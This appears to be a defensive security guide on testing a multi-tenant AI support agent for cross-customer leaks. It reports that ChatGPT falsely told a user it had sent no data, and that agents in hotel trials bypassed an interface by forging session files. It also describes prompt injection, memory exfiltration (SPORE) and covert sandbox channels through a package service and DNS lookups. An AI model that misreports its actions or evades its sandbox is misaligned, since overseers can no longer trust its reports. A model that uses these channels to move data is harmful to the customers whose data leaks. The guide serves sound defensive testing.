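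The production hotel system uses the guarded code path because changes to the production database need approval. Baig and colleagues tested the views on a local copy. In production, they queried every permitted table as one real user and found no rows outside that user's entitlement. This result supports the design but doesn't show that every path is safe, because the test covered only one user with one set of hotels.

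The guarded path also needs an accurate list of which column identifies the tenant in each table and whether the table marks old rows as deleted. Engineers wrote the hotel system's list by hand, and a comparison with the live database found three errors. One error caused queries to return deleted records. The company should run this comparison automatically, since any change to the database can make the list wrong.

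### Joined tables, missing owners and reused connections

A join combines rows from two tables, and a filter on one table does not restrict the other. Suppose an accountant works for two of the client firms and has one contact record, which the first firm created. The second firm's invoices point to that record. A search that joins invoices to contacts but filters only the invoices by firm will show the second firm the phone number and notes that the first firm saved.

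Baig and colleagues found this pattern in the hotel system, where a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record created at another. In the worst relationship between tables, 15.72% of rows crossed from one hotel to another, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. In another relationship involving the same source table, about 0.0014% of rows crossed. About two fifths of the relationships they audited had at least one crossing, so a reviewer cannot tell from the table names which joins are safe.

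Their builder lets tools use only declared joins and requires both rows to have the same owner. It also now logs both tables instead of only the first. The same-owner requirement may cause a legitimate booking to lose its guest's details or disappear from the results, depending on how the engineer wrote the join. For the accountant, the company could store a separate contact record for each firm.

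Hiding rows that have no recorded owner prevents a leak but can make answers wrong. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had a blank hotel field, so the filter hid them from everybody. If half of the support agent's payment rows lacked an owner, the agent could tell the bookkeeper that her firm had paid only once.

Reused database connections can leak data even when every query is correct. Opening a connection is slow, so programs usually keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. If a connection is still restricted to the previous user's data, the next user receives the previous user's rows, and the log shows nothing unusual.

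Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They reached the database through a virtual private network, so the delay would be shorter with servers closer together. A faster design would reuse connections and reset the scope each time a request borrows one. They had not built it because a faulty reset would cause the leak they were trying to prevent, but after measuring the delay they thought they should reconsider.

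### What the filters cost in speed

A filter for a single tenant compares a column with one value, so the database can use an index to go straight to the matching rows. A user with several tenants needs a filter that matches a list, and some ways of writing it pass the tenant column through a function, which forces the database to scan the whole index. On one large table, such a filter took 5.8 seconds with three tenants. Putting the list in a small temporary table and joining it to the data took 0.1 seconds. This method helped only where the tenant column had an index, and about a fifth of the tables lacked one.

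Restricted views can use the faster method, while the guarded code path writes the list into each query. The median times show how they compare as the entitlement grows:

| Tenants in scope | Guarded code path | Query in the form the views use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 1.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 20 | 10.1 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 30 | 10.8 seconds | Not measured |

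When the number of tenants went from 10 to 15, the database switched to a different index for the guarded path, and the query time rose roughly tenfold. The account manager, who has 30 firms, would wait about 11 seconds for each query. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the lack of an index that combines the tenant with the deletion date. They could not test whether adding one would help because their copy of the database was read-only.

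These times come from one company's database, but they show that the safer design doesn't have to be slower and that a company should measure its filters with its largest entitlements. A token limited to one firm avoids the long lists. However, the guarded path was also slow with a single tenant, because the database used an inefficient query plan.

### One token for each user and task

The support agent uses a single service credential, so the database has no information about who is asking. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends authentication tied to an identity and narrowly scoped permissions. For the support agent, the login service would issue a token for each ticket. The token would name the user and the firm, list the permitted tools, and expire soon after the task is expected to finish. The harness would hold the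 token and attach it to each call, so the model would never see it.

The harness should not pass the database token on to other services. If it sends the token to an outside translation tool, whoever runs that tool can use the token to read the firm's records. Each service needs its own token and must reject tokens issued for any other service. Asana, the project management software company, follows this rule in its current MCP server. Tokens for MCP applications work only with that server, which limits the damage if somebody steals one. Asana's developer guide describes this separation as an MCP security best practice.

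Short-lived tokens require the login service to be available throughout the day, and a task that waits overnight for a person's approval needs a new token in the morning. The harness should request that token from the login service, which checks that the user still has access. If the harness could renew tokens by itself, an attacker who controlled it could keep access indefinitely.

### Asana's 2025 exposure

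Asana released its first MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their project data from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug in the server. In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana warned customers that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other MCP users. Asana said the exposure did not result from a hack, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

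TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* notes that each user's access scope limited what they could see. A person with access to tasks and projects might therefore have reached those of other companies. According to the status updates collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana first described the shutdown as maintenance, then mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June.

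Lyons reported in The Register that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. In SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), a newsletter from a security training organisation, one commentator attributed the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls. That could describe a missing filter, a badly checked tenant argument or a join, so the incident is not evidence for any one of them. It does show that a tool server at a large software company could expose customers' data to other customers for about five weeks without an attacker.

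Asana's response also depended on logs. It offered customers logs of their MCP users' activity and asked them to delete any data that belonged to another organisation. Such data could also remain in the chat history or memory of an outside AI application, where Asana could not delete it. The software company should therefore log the firm, the user and the record numbers for every tool result. The hotel system's log recorded which tables a query used but not which tenant filter it applied, so when a user had access to several hotels, a query for the wrong one looked the same as a correct one.

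### Private memory in a tool's arguments

The filters described so far control what a tool returns, but an agent also sends data out in the arguments of its tool calls. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, SPORE, in which a malicious tool uses these arguments to collect a user's private memory. The attack works even if each user has a separate memory store that no other user can open.

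The fault is in how the agent connects memory to tools. In the designs studied, the harness automatically searches the user's memory for notes related to whatever the agent has just received, including a tool's reply. It adds these notes to the prompt, and the model can copy them into its next call to the same tool. A hostile tool supplier can therefore influence which notes the agent retrieves and where they go. No user gains access to another user's memory, so a test that looks only for leaks between users would miss this leak.

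Gao and colleagues gave a test agent 200 medical notes and measured how many the tool's owner could collect:

| Use of the malicious tool | Share of notes collected |
|---|---|
| 200 requests that use the tool | 80.0% |
| 20 requests that use it, each followed by other questions in the same conversation | 47.0% |
| One request that uses it, followed by 200 everyday questions in new conversations | 76.5% |

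The last result was possible because the attack left a note in long-term memory that made the agent call the tool again. The everyday questions were on the same topic as that note, and the share fell to 42.0% when they were less closely related. On Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, the attack collected between 29.5% and 67.5% of the test notes. These agents placed few limits on what they sent to a tool, so a harness that restricts arguments should leak less.

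Defences based on language helped but left much of the memory exposed. In the test with 200 requests, an instruction not to send private data reduced the share from 80.0% to 32.5%, and a model that filtered the tool's replies reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues instead recommend that the platform classify notes by sensitivity and restrict which ones each tool may receive, but they did not test this.

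If the support agent checks postal addresses with an outside supplier's tool that accepts free text, the supplier could collect notes about all 200 client firms through it. The fix is similar to the one for email, in that the model supplies a contact number and the harness looks up the address and sends only that. The harness should also search memory using the customer's ticket, never an outside tool's reply. Sending only a looked-up value works less well for a translation service, which has to receive whole sentences. In that case, the company can run its own translation model or accept that the supplier will see the text.

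Access tokens can make such a leak worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a tool that requires a login may read the user's identity from the token and attach it to the notes. The company can give each outside tool a different random identifier for the user, so that its supplier cannot match notes by name or combine them with another supplier's records. The notes themselves may still reveal who the user is.

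### Testing a tool list

A reviewer can begin with the list of tools and their arguments. An argument can select a tenant even if its name does not mention one, because an invoice number belongs to a particular firm. Part of the support agent's list might look like this:

| Tool and argument | How another firm's data could leak | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Find invoices, by firm and month | The model picks the firm | Remove the firm argument |
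| Open an invoice, by number | The number may belong to another firm | Keep the number, and have the database check its owner |
| Run a database query, as text | The model can ask for any firm | Replace it with fixed queries |
| Choose a firm, by name | The model can pick any firm the user may see | Let the user choose on screen |
| Check an address, as free text | The model can send private notes to the supplier | Accept a contact number and look up the address |

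The reviewer then tests the running system, using invented data for two firms, A and B:

1. Call each tool directly, without the model. Use an employee who is entitled to both firms and a token for A alone, and ask for B's records by every identifier the tool accepts. Each call should fail with the same error as a request for a record that does not exist. Ask for A's records as well, to confirm that the tool works.
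2. Add a firm argument that the tool does not declare. The server should reject the call.
3. Send an expired token, a token with a changed firm, and a valid token issued for a different service. The server should refuse all three and accept the correct one.
4. Log in with the application's own database account and read a table directly. If rows from both firms appear, the database is not enforcing the separation, and the review should record that account as a single point of failure.
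5. For every pair of tables that a tool joins, count the rows whose two sides belong to different firms. Also count the rows with no owner.
6. Alternate A's and B's requests over a small pool of reused connections, and make some of them fail or time out partway through. Check that each result contains only the right firm's rows.
7. Look for any file, variable or setting that determines the scope and that the agent can change. This includes session files that belong to other runs.
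8. Plant invented facts in A's memory and run tasks that use each outside tool. Replace the supplier's service with a test version that asks for more than it needs, and search everything the agent sends to it for the planted facts.
9. Time each query for users with one, 10, 15 and 30 firms, because staff may look for a way around a filter that makes them wait 11 seconds.

The direct calls in the first three tests need no model, so the company can run them automatically whenever an engineer adds or changes a tool.

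## What can cross between customers' separate sandboxes and agents?

Suppose the support agent can also run short programs, for example to compare a firm's spreadsheet with its invoices. Each of the 200 client firms has its own sandbox, and network rules stop the sandboxes from contacting one another. But they all install software from the same package mirror, which the company runs. If a program in one sandbox can attach a note to a package and a program in another can read it, data can pass between the sandboxes through the mirror.

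### The shared-service test

As on the map of routes, W(x) is everyone who can influence an item x. Let R(x) be everyone who can observe it. Firm A's sandbox can send data to firm B's if there is any item x for which

A ∈ W(x) and B ∈ R(x)

The item can be a file, but also a name, a tag or an error message. The network rules block 39,800 one-way connections between the 200 sandboxes (200 × 199), and one item that every sandbox can write and read restores them all. The reviewer therefore examines services instead of pairs of sandboxes:

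1. From inside a sandbox, list everything a program can reach, including shared folders, tools and the service that turns internet names into addresses.
2. For each service, list every operation it accepts from the sandbox, even those the agent never uses.
3. Run the two-tenant canary test through each operation, planting values in names and metadata (information about an item, such as its tags) as well as contents.
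4. Add every match to the map as an unclassified path.
5. Repeat the test after each upgrade, because a new version may add a writable field.

For the support agent, the test might find these paths:

| Service | What firm A can change | What firm B can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Tags on a package | The same tags |
| File store | The names of its files | An error when it chooses a name already in use |
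| Job queue | The titles and number of its jobs | The titles, and a longer wait |
| Error tracker | The text of an error report | The report, if B can search the tracker |

The file store leaks even if B cannot open A's files. An error about a file called "merger-plan" reveals that another firm has one.

### ChatGPT's shared package service

CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Check Point Research, part of a security company, found a path of this kind in ChatGPT in June 2026 and published it on 8 September. When a task needs code, ChatGPT runs it in a container separate from other accounts' containers. Willison's *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) reported in January that code in the container could not reach the internet but could install packages through internal proxies.

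TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the internal package service, which was meant for delivering software, let containers attach properties to stored items. A container from any account could read what another had written, so accounts could pass messages to each other through the service.

eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes the demonstration. The victim sent an ordinary message, and ChatGPT answered it. Meanwhile, it also picked up a command from the package service, read the victim's connected Gmail account and returned the result through the same service. The attacker did not need the victim's password or a server to receive the data.

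An attacker could get at someone's mail through the shared channel only if the victim had connected Gmail, the victim brought the attacker's instruction into the session, and ChatGPT followed it. The victim could bring the instruction in by pasting a malicious prompt, opening a shared conversation that contained it, or using a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that somebody else has configured).

In a fault tree, these conditions and the shared channel form one cut set, so removing any of them would stop the attack. Reviewers cannot count on users never pasting hostile text, and they assume that the model will obey it, so they can only target the channel and the permissions. OpenAI's "Always ask" setting requires approval before a connected app acts, but the user still has to read the request. Without that setting, the victim had little warning. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施*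 (2026), a small "Talked to Gmail" label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service involved. Any replacement needs the same test. Check Point warns that other assistants could have the same weakness. It has a commercial interest in such warnings, but InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) notes that a shared internal service also became an unplanned channel in the separate Hugging Face incident.

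The support agent's outbound proxy would miss such an exchange because it checks only traffic to the internet, and requests to the package mirror stay inside the company's network.

### An overlooked way out

A sandbox can also have a way out that its designers overlooked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes a ChatGPT container that could not open internet connections but could still look up domain names. A lookup can send the requested name to servers outside the company, so data can leave in the name and instructions can return in the answer.

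Other safeguards depended on the container being unable to send data out. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but no request appeared in this case because the model treated the container as closed. In Check Point's demonstration, a custom GPT acting as a doctor sent a patient's name and medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked, ChatGPT answered that it had not sent the data anywhere. A reviewer should therefore check network records instead of asking the model where data went.

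OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem internally and finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. The company running the support agent can give its sandboxes a lookup service that answers only for internal names, since programs with no internet access have little need to look up any others.

### When one client receives another's reply

Even if every sandbox is closed, a tool server can send a reply to the wrong customer. This fault affected the official TypeScript SDK for the tool standard MCP. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity 7.1 out of 10.

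The kit uses one object in memory for the server and another, called a transport, to pass messages to and from clients. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, reports that data leaks when engineers reuse one transport for several clients' requests, or one server object for several transports. Both mistakes are most common in stateless deployments, where the server keeps no session between requests.

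Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains how a reused transport misdirects replies. The transport matches each request number to the connection waiting for the answer, but clients number their requests with a simple counter, so two clients can use the same number. On the support agent, the leak could happen like this:

1. The run handling the bookkeeper's ticket sends request 7, which asks for her firm's invoices.
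2. Before the reply is ready, a run for another firm sends its own request 7. The transport now matches number 7 to the second run's connection.
3. The database returns the bookkeeper's invoices, and the transport delivers them to the other firm's run.

The query had the correct tenant filter, and the database log shows a legitimate request. A tester can reveal the error by sending requests with the same number from two test firms and delaying the first reply until the second request has arrived.

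Upgrading does not make a shared object safe. According to PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, version 1.26.0 raises an error where earlier versions silently sent the reply to the wrong client. A company that upgrades without changing its code may therefore stop the leak but cause an outage. The full fix is to create a new server object and transport for each session, or for each request if the server is stateless. This uses more memory and adds some set-up time.

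### Private data that never appears in the final answer

Suppose the company splits the support agent into three agents: one reads tickets, one handles billing and one writes emails. The email to the bookkeeper mentions only her $120 refund, but the billing agent may have sent the email agent her whole ticket and a year of invoices. If the email agent serves all 200 firms and keeps what it receives, her firm's data is now in another shared store.

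El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much unnecessary data agents pass to one another. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, of which the agents needed three. A run counted as a leak if any unneeded field appeared in the place being checked. The 4,979 runs used five models:

| Where an unneeded field appeared | Share of runs |
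|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from a team of agents | 27.2% |
| The team's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages within the team | 68.8% |
| Any of the three places in the team | 68.9% |

Teams of agents exposed less data in their final answers than single agents did, but more data overall. In one workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then returned an ordinary appointment confirmation.

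El Yagoubi and colleagues state that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is a share of all the team runs, because it is the difference between the 68.9% that leaked and the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer. Such a check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

The messages stayed within one system, and a single unneeded field was enough for a run to count. The rates therefore do not mean that two thirds of runs gave data to a stranger. Half of the tasks also included an attack, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

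Searching the messages for planted values would also miss most leaks. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tested detection methods, searching for exact planted values found 8% of leaks. Also searching for recognisable formats such as card numbers raised that to 18%, and adding a language model that could recognise paraphrases raised it to 93%.

### How the layout changes who receives the data

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested only teams in which a coordinator delegates to workers. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 of the same scenarios in six layouts. They followed one private value in each and recorded whether it reached an agent that was not in the original pair. Without an attacker, the results were:

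| Layout | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| Two original agents | 0% |
| Seven agents, one coordinating the other six | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The first layout's result is necessarily zero because it has no added agents. In the other layouts, the connections between agents mattered more than the number of agents. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all layouts and attack levels, so a company that measured only that share would not notice the data reaching more agents.

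The comparison between layouts is more reliable than the individual rates. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of scenarios. By their definitions, that share should not exceed the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure.

It is unclear whether a central coordinator is safer. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe an earlier study, MAMA, in which denser and more centralised layouts leaked more to an attacker who repeatedly probed the agents' memory. In their own tests, the layout with one coordinator exposed the value to the fewest additional agents, but the agents in those tests were only passing on information during normal work. The choice of software framework also changed leakage by a factor of 150, even with the same layout. The company should therefore measure leakage among its own agents before rearranging them.

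Agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of turns that sought confirmation, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. If the email agent asks whether a refund has gone through, the harness can limit the billing agent's answer to yes or no.

### Sending only what the recipient needs

Removing every private value from messages protects data but can stop the agents from doing their work. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite AgentLeak's finding that this reduced task success by 30 to 65 percentage points. They built a filter called RECONS that detects private values and changes only those the recipient isn't allowed to have.

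RECONS reduced the share of unauthorised disclosures that remained from 96.7% to 29.25%, close to the 28.3% achieved by removing every detected value. But RECONS preserved 94.1% of authorised disclosures, while removing every detected value preserved 20.5%. The test supplied the rules about who could receive each value, which a company would have to write itself.

Values that the detector missed made up 95.5% of the remaining unauthorised disclosures. The company can avoid depending on a detector if the harness builds each message from permitted fields. For a refund, the email agent needs only a ticket number, an outcome from a fixed list, an amount and a date, which the harness can fill from the company's records. An unusual complaint will not fit those fields, so it needs either a staff member or a filtered free-text message.

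Leaving a value out of messages may be enough to protect it. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 179,098 messages and combinations in which the value did not appear directly, and confirmed no case in which a reader could reconstruct it. An attacker with other information about the customer might still reconstruct it.

### What the repairs cost

| Fault | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes can write to the package mirror | Make it read-only from inside the sandboxes | Staff have to add packages, and programs need somewhere else to save files |
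| A service has to store customers' data | Run a separate instance, with its own credential, for each firm | 200 instances to run and update |
| Sandboxes can change tags or descriptions | Block those operations | Features that use them stop working |
| Name lookups lead outside | Answer only for internal names | A list of names to maintain |
| Clients share a server object | Create one for each session | More memory and set-up time |
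| Agents send each other too much | Build messages from permitted fields | Staff handle cases that do not fit |

All 200 firms can share one read-only package mirror if it contains no customer data, but services that store customers' files get separate instances.

A read-only mirror can still leak information through timing, as a shared key-value cache does, if it downloads a package from the internet only when a sandbox first requests it. A package's name can reveal something about a firm's work, so the company should load approved packages in advance and refuse requests for any others.

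## How is the whole review carried out, and what counts as a pass?

The software company now has a set of tests and a list of faults in its support agent. It still has to decide what order to run the tests in, which findings should stop a release, and how much a clean result proves.

### The order of work

Each step depends on earlier ones. The reviewer cannot trace text through an unlisted component, and comparing two LLM judges is a waste of time if a timeout causes the system to skip both.

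| Step | Input | Evidence it must leave | Finding that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Design documents and the running system | A dated list of components, tools, stores and credentials, each with a version and an owner | Something is running that is not on the list |
| Source-to-sink map | The inventory | Every route, with a decision, a reason and a name | An unclassified path |
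| Removal test | The inventory and a list of harms | The worst outcome for each component, both unavailable and under an attacker's control | A single point of failure for a serious harm that nobody has accepted in writing |
| Tenant tests | Two test firms with planted facts | Logs of what each search and tool call returned | One firm's fact in the other firm's prompt, results or stores |
| Joint test of the guardrails | One set of harmful and legitimate cases | Every check's verdict on every case | More joint misses than the limit the company set beforehand |
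| Repair | The findings | The change, its owner and an updated map | A serious finding with neither a repair nor a written acceptance |
| Retest | The repaired system and the cases that failed | Results with the repair switched off and on | The fault remains, or the two results are the same |

The agent passes when every test has run and no blocking finding remains. A test that did not run counts as a gap. Baig and colleagues follow this rule in their study of the hotel system. The tests of the link to the login service did not run during the reported measurements, and the researchers list this among the limits of their evidence.

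The reviewer also has to record in the evidence which configuration they tested. The hotel system's software will not start until an operator chooses whether the database or the application applies the tenant filter. Baig and colleagues set no default because one would leave a security decision to whoever wrote the configuration code.

### The completed review of the support agent

| Finding | Remedy | Retest |
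|---|---|---|
| The gateway lets calls through when a check times out | Fail closed, and queue emails and refunds | Delay each check beyond two seconds; nothing goes out |
| The gateway allows every action if its policy file is missing | Start with no permissions | Start it without the file; it refuses every action |
| One credential opens the database and the mail service | A separate mail service, and a database token for each ticket | Try the gateway's credentials on the mail server; all fail |
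| A compromised package could run in every component | Fixed versions and verified signatures | Offer the build an altered package; the build stops |
| Refunds below $200 have no combined limit | A daily cap in the payment system | Request 50 refunds of $199; payments stop at the cap |
| The classifier and the judge miss many of the same attacks | A program that compares each refund with the original charge | Run all the checks on new cases, then have people attack them |
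| A false statement in a ticket can cause a refund weeks later | No memory in refund runs, and amounts only from payment records | Plant the note, restart the system and ask again later; no money leaves |
| A web page can lead the agent to send records inside a web address | The model picks pages by number from a fixed list | Replace the model with a program that tries other addresses; none loads |
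| A reply can send a firm's invoices to a stranger | No customer records in a reply until the sender has logged in | File a ticket in a firm's name without logging in; the reply has no records |
| A coding agent reads strangers' text in the logs | Logs that hold record numbers instead of prompts | Put a unique sentence in a ticket; no log contains it |
| The document search ignores ownership | One search service that adds the firm's filter | Search as firm B for a passage that only firm A has; nothing returns |
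| Notes in memory have no owner | An owner on every note, which the store checks at each read | Run the background jobs on both firms' notes, then search as B; no note of A's returns |
| The answer cache ignores ownership | Separate entries for each firm and level of permission | Ask A's question as B; the cache finds no match |
| The model server reuses one firm's text for another | A secret value for each firm after the shared instructions | Send the same text as A and B; only the instructions match |
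| The invoice tool lets the model name a firm | The firm comes from the ticket's token | Ask for B's invoice with A's token; the server refuses |
| An outside address checker can collect private notes | The harness looks up the address and sends only that | Plant facts in memory; the supplier receives none |
| Sandboxes can exchange notes through the package mirror | A read-only mirror | Try to tag a package from A's sandbox; the mirror refuses |
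| A run can receive another firm's reply | A new server object for each session | Reuse one request number across two firms; each gets its own reply |

The guardrail retest needs new cases because the company chose the refund program based on its results on the old ones. Five of the 500 old cases would still get through, but the share would probably be higher for new cases.

The remedies also add single points of failure. The mail and search services are two, and the login service is now another because it can issue a token for any firm. The company should give each service a single job and record who accepted the remaining risk.

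### Inspection and trials

Some of these retests check structural claims, such as "no tool lets the model choose the firm". A reviewer checks such a claim by inspecting every path, and a single exception disproves it. A behavioural claim is about how often something happens, such as the model refusing to fetch another firm's data, and trials can only put a bound on that rate.

Software can do much of the inspection. The program that searched the hotel system's code for tools that bypass the tenant filter checked every tool. Its result holds only for the version of the code it examined, so Baig and colleagues recommend running it continuously.

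An inspection also fails if its list of paths is incomplete. In the 373 hotel trials, some agents bypassed a well-designed interface by forging session files. The reviewer therefore has to inspect the agent's tools and every file, command and credential it can reach.

For a leak between customers, the company should require a structural claim, supported by inspection and tests designed to disprove it. A measured rate is enough for minor harms, such as a wrong answer about opening hours, if the company sets the acceptable rate before it sees the results.

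### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose a tester sends n probes from firm B, none returns firm A's data, and each probe had the same independent probability p of leaking. The probability of getting n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

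The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate after 300 clean probes. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 of this size would come back clean.

A 1% bound is weak for a busy service. If the support agent handles a million similar requests a month, 300 clean probes are consistent with anywhere from zero to 10,000 leaks a month. The tester would need three million clean probes to lower the bound to one leak a month. Inspecting the search filter takes less work and gives stronger evidence.

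The rule suits one of the hotel system's tests fairly well. Baig and colleagues ran 500 randomly chosen guest records through the function that masks personal data. It masked every telephone number and reduced every date of birth to a year. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.6% for records like those, but this bound doesn't cover a new column whose name the function doesn't recognise.

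Most tests of agents fit the assumptions less well, because testers often repeat the same probes. Suppose the 300 probes are ten questions asked 30 times each, and the search returns the same passages every time. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%. (With so few results, the tester should solve the first equation exactly, because the approximation 3/n gives 30%.) Varying the questions, the planted facts and the order of requests adds more information than repeating the same probes.

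The probes also have to resemble real use. If data leaks only when a server restarts under heavy traffic, no number of probes on a quiet system will reveal it.

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average failure rate over requests like those in the test. It doesn't limit an attacker's success rate, because an attacker chooses requests instead of drawing them at random. If one wording in 1,000 makes the agent leak, a test with 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of finding nothing, but an attacker who finds such a wording can use it every time.

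### Tests that cannot fail

A pass counts as evidence only if the test could have failed. One early test of the hotel system's tenant filter could not fail, because it recorded a verdict that the programmer had written in advance, whatever the query returned. Baig and colleagues replaced it with a test that examines the returned rows. When they inserted four hostile conditions into queries, only the permitted hotel's rows came back.

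Some versions of this mistake are harder to notice. In another test, the database received a list of permitted hotels with one valid entry and two damaged ones. It returned no rows, but the test user had no records at the valid hotel, so the result could not show whether the valid entry still worked. Baig and colleagues point this out and used separate tests to check valid entries.

Their model trials have a similar problem. They report no leaks in 108 trials that tested a blatant injection against one of two defences, either a tool with no hotel argument or a rule in the prompt. All 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6, and those models had also refused the same injections in all 56 trials without either defence, so the lack of leaks is almost no evidence that the defences work. The older GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 45 of 72 undefended trials, so trying the defences on them would have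 been a real test.

Automated tests can also hide errors. Patel (2026), chief executive of the security testing company Redfox Cybersecurity, published a sample program that runs a two-tenant canary test. It skips any request that fails to connect and looks for the planted value in whatever text the server returns. If the test accounts' logins had expired, every reply would be an error message without that value, and the program would report no leaks.

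Running the test with the ownership filter switched off catches such mistakes. If firm B's search still shows no leak, the tester has to fix the test before relying on it.

A test can also rely on a false description of the system. Tests built on the assumption that the hotel system's hand-written list of tenant columns is correct cannot find errors in it. Baig and colleagues added a check that compares the list with the live database every time the tests run. It confirms that each tenant column exists and has the listed type, that the database marks deleted rows the way the list describes, and that every query the software builds will run. The check exposed the list's three wrong settings.

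The support agent's inventory needs the same comparison, because the company's documents did not show that three defences share a gateway. The reviewer should query each running server for the tools it offers, test which systems accept each credential, and compare the results with the inventory.

Retests that compare two versions should alternate between them. Baig and colleagues first timed each form of a database query in a separate block of runs and concluded that the wrong one was faster. The database was also serving live traffic, which changed between blocks. When they alternated the queries, the result reversed.

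### Which changes reopen the review?

A pass applies to one version of the system. The company does not need to repeat every test after every change, but some changes undermine particular results:

| Change | What it can affect | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or argument | It may add a sink or let the model name another firm | The map, direct tool calls and guardrail cases for that tool |
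| A new data source | More people can write text that the agent reads | The map, and tenant tests of every store that keeps the data |
| A different model or version | Refusal rates and the checks' joint misses | The guardrail test and attacks by people |
| A cache or connection pool added for speed | Data from one request may remain for the next | Tenant tests under load |
| A change to prompts, indexes or database tables | Filters and labels may no longer match the data | The canary test and the comparison with the live database |
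| A change to the gateway, credentials or policy files | Several protections may depend on one component | The removal test |

Changing the model can greatly alter the failure rate even if the company changes none of its own code. In the hotel trials, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed a fake system command in all 18 undefended trials, while the three GPT-5.6 models obeyed it in none of 15. Results from Anthropic's model alone had suggested that models resist such attacks well. Results from the older OpenAI and Google models reversed that impression, and GPT-5.6 then reversed the result for OpenAI. Baig and colleagues conclude that a company cannot measure its failure rate once and rely on it afterwards. Structural results carry over to a new model if its tools, files and credentials stay the same.

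Engineers may not realise that a connection pool affects security, and Baig and colleagues suspect that reusing connections is the mistake a well-meaning engineer is most likely to reintroduce. Ordinary tests rarely catch leaks from a shared answer cache, because these leaks appear only when two customers ask similar questions. The company's release process should therefore flag any change to the code that opens connections or stores answers, even if the engineer describes it as a speed improvement.

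Patel advises running the canary test at every release and stopping the release if it finds a leak. His company sells such tests, but the advice is sensible because an automated test costs little to repeat. Having skilled people attack the system costs far more, so a company can reserve that for new models, new tools that can take actions, and a fixed date each year.

### What published guidance asks for

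Published guidance covers much of the same ground, mostly as advice about how to design an agent. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and describes it as a list of the most critical risks, drawn up with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the list's principle of "least agency", or giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. The article also advises companies to use the list for threat modelling before they deploy an agent. The source-to-sink map is one form of threat modelling.

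New Zealand's cyber security centre wrote the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) with five agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the five is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. The support agent already issues refunds and reads 200 firms' records, so the company would be following this advice late, but it could still withdraw the refund tool until the retests pass.

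The Frontier Model Forum recommends narrow permissions, controls outside the model's reasoning, and human confirmation of high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people may click through approvals, creating an illusion of oversight. It sets no tests for these measures in its brief and acknowledges that many problems in agent security lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

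AWS gives more detailed instructions for memory. Besides separate namespaces and alarms, it recommends exercises in which testers try to poison the memory, but its memory guidance does not specify how many attempts to make or what result counts as a pass. AWS also suggests signing sensitive notes when the agent writes them and checking the signatures when the agent reads them. This check would detect a note altered after signing, but it would miss the false setup-fee note because the agent wrote and signed it.

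The company can turn each piece of advice into a test with a clear result:

| Guidance | Advice | Test on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
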